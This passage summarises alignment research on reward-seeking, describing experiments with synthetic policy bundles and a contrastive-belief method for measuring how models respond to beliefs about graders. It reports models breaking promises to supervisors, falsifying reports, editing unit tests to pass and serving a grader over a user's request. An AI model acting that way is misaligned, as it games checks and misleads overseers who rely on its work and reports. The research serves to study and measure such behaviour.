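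In the earlier experiment with the names Alice and Bob, the model that began refusing B questions was still able to answer them. The A and B questions differed only in their labels, and accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 percent, close to the original model's 65 percent. The reward for answering A had strengthened the Alice policy, including its refusal of B questions. The same pattern appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

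In a larger experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues used six labels, A to F, and built 20 component policies that each answered questions with three of the labels and refused the rest. They then rewarded correct answers on A, D and F, which is closer to a summed reward because each label contributed much as a separate term would. After training, nearly all of the model's responses came from the one policy that answered all three. Accuracy on those labels rose to about 60 percent, and accuracy on B, C and E fell to zero.

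The policies that answered two of the three rewarded labels eventually declined, but under linear credit they should grow at first. If all 20 policies start with equal shares and always answer their own labels correctly, the average reward is 0.5. The best policy earns 1, and the nine that answer two rewarded labels each earn 0.67. Under the replicator equation, those nine start to shrink once the best policy produces about 21 percent of responses, because the average reward then exceeds 0.67.

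In a third experiment, the labels were years. Each component policy answered questions up to a cutoff year and refused later ones. In the fine-tuning data, 80 percent of answers came from the policy with a 2024 cutoff, 15 percent from the 2025 policy and 5 percent from the 2026 policy. After training on 2025 questions, the 2025 policy produced 81 percent of responses. After further training on 2026 questions, the 2026 policy produced 96 percent. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero.

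The 2025 and 2026 policies both answer 2025 questions, so the first round of training gave no reason to prefer either. The 2025 policy ended up producing more responses than the 2026 policy, presumably because it was more common to begin with. If training had preserved the 3-to-1 ratio in the data and eliminated the 2024 policy, the 2025 policy would have produced 75 percent of responses.

These experiments can't show whether ordinary models contain such bundles, because the researchers built the bundles themselves and had each policy state its name. In one test, Barzdukas and colleagues replaced the artificial labels with two kinds of reading and science questions, and in another they replaced the names with reasoning languages, but they found it hard to make all the tasks more natural at once. The experiments also don't show how common it might become for policies to act on beliefs about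 a grader, because none of the component policies did so.

### Changing beliefs about the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the research organization Apollo Research, tested the second possibility more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking by how strongly a model's actions depend on its beliefs about the grader and the grader's preferences. The term "grader" covers reward models, programs that score tests, and monitors that watch a model after release.

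A model's written reasoning is an incomplete guide to what it responds to. In one selected example, a user asked for an odd number, while stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model explained that it would satisfy the grader and returned 4. But in the team's targeted tests, two checkpoints (saved versions from a training run) took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent of transcripts and mentioned graders in only 30 to 32 percent.

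The researchers therefore changed each model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described what a grader rewards. The documents never showed an AI acting on that information, because the model might have simply copied the behavior. The researchers didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt, which would have been easier, because models sometimes recognized such statements as tests.

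Changing beliefs about the grader alone gave misleading results, because models often inferred that users or developers wanted the same thing. Højmark and colleagues solved this by setting the grader against another authority. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers a feature $f$ and the developer prefers its opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

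$$\text{rate of } f \text{ in the first copy} - \text{rate of } f \text{ in the second copy}$$

Both copies face the same tasks, so a fixed habit or a tendency tied to the task should contribute little to this gap.

They first used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The competing authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. They applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Each checkpoint required 36 fine-tuned copies. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the grader's advantage over each of the other three authorities grew from early to late in training. Gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on simple Python tasks and mixed on some harder ones.

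They then set honesty against completing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed that tool to finish its programming task. In one condition, the documents indicated that the grader rewarded task completion and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the documents reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

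| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it read any documents, so most of the gap comes from how much more honest it became when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. After reading the documents, the early checkpoint broke its promise less often in both conditions, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty. In a second test, where a model could falsify a report, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

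Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks scored by unit tests, and both learned to edit the tests. On a choice of Python style unrelated to cheating, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Reward hacking doesn't require reward-seeking, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary on OpenAI's alignment blog. A model could learn to skip difficult tests without considering who scores them. But the change in an unrelated style choice suggests these models learned something more general.

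### How far the grader measurements go

The method works best for comparing versions of one model. Documents about one authority may be more convincing than those about another, which could bias the absolute gap. But this bias can't as easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints, because the documents were the same. Højmark and colleagues also found that the increase wasn't adequately explained by later checkpoints being better at absorbing or recalling the documents.

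To check the measurement, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known authority, and tested whether the gap identified that authority. It did for all three on simple Python tasks. On the other three tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which had originally favored the grader. A small gap in a new model is also hard to interpret, because the model may not recall the documents while working.

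The late o3 checkpoint's promise-breaking depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader, which is difficult to explain by fixed tendencies and accompanying habits alone. However, the results come from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. Fine-tuning on the documents could also have changed more than the intended beliefs.

The measurement can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. It also doesn't meet Turner's standard for a reward optimizer. In the promise test, following the grader meant completing the programming task, and the researchers didn't let the model choose between the task and the reward signal itself.

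It also doesn't show whether the model represents a total or handles one criterion at a time. The documents described a single preference, such as honesty or double quotation marks, and the researchers didn't vary the terms of a summed reward. One could test this more directly by training a model on correctness plus format, then using documents to teach one copy that format now counts twice as much and another that it counts half as much. If the model represents the weighted total, the first copy should give up more correctness than the second to keep the right format. If it has only separate tendencies, both copies should make the same trade-off.
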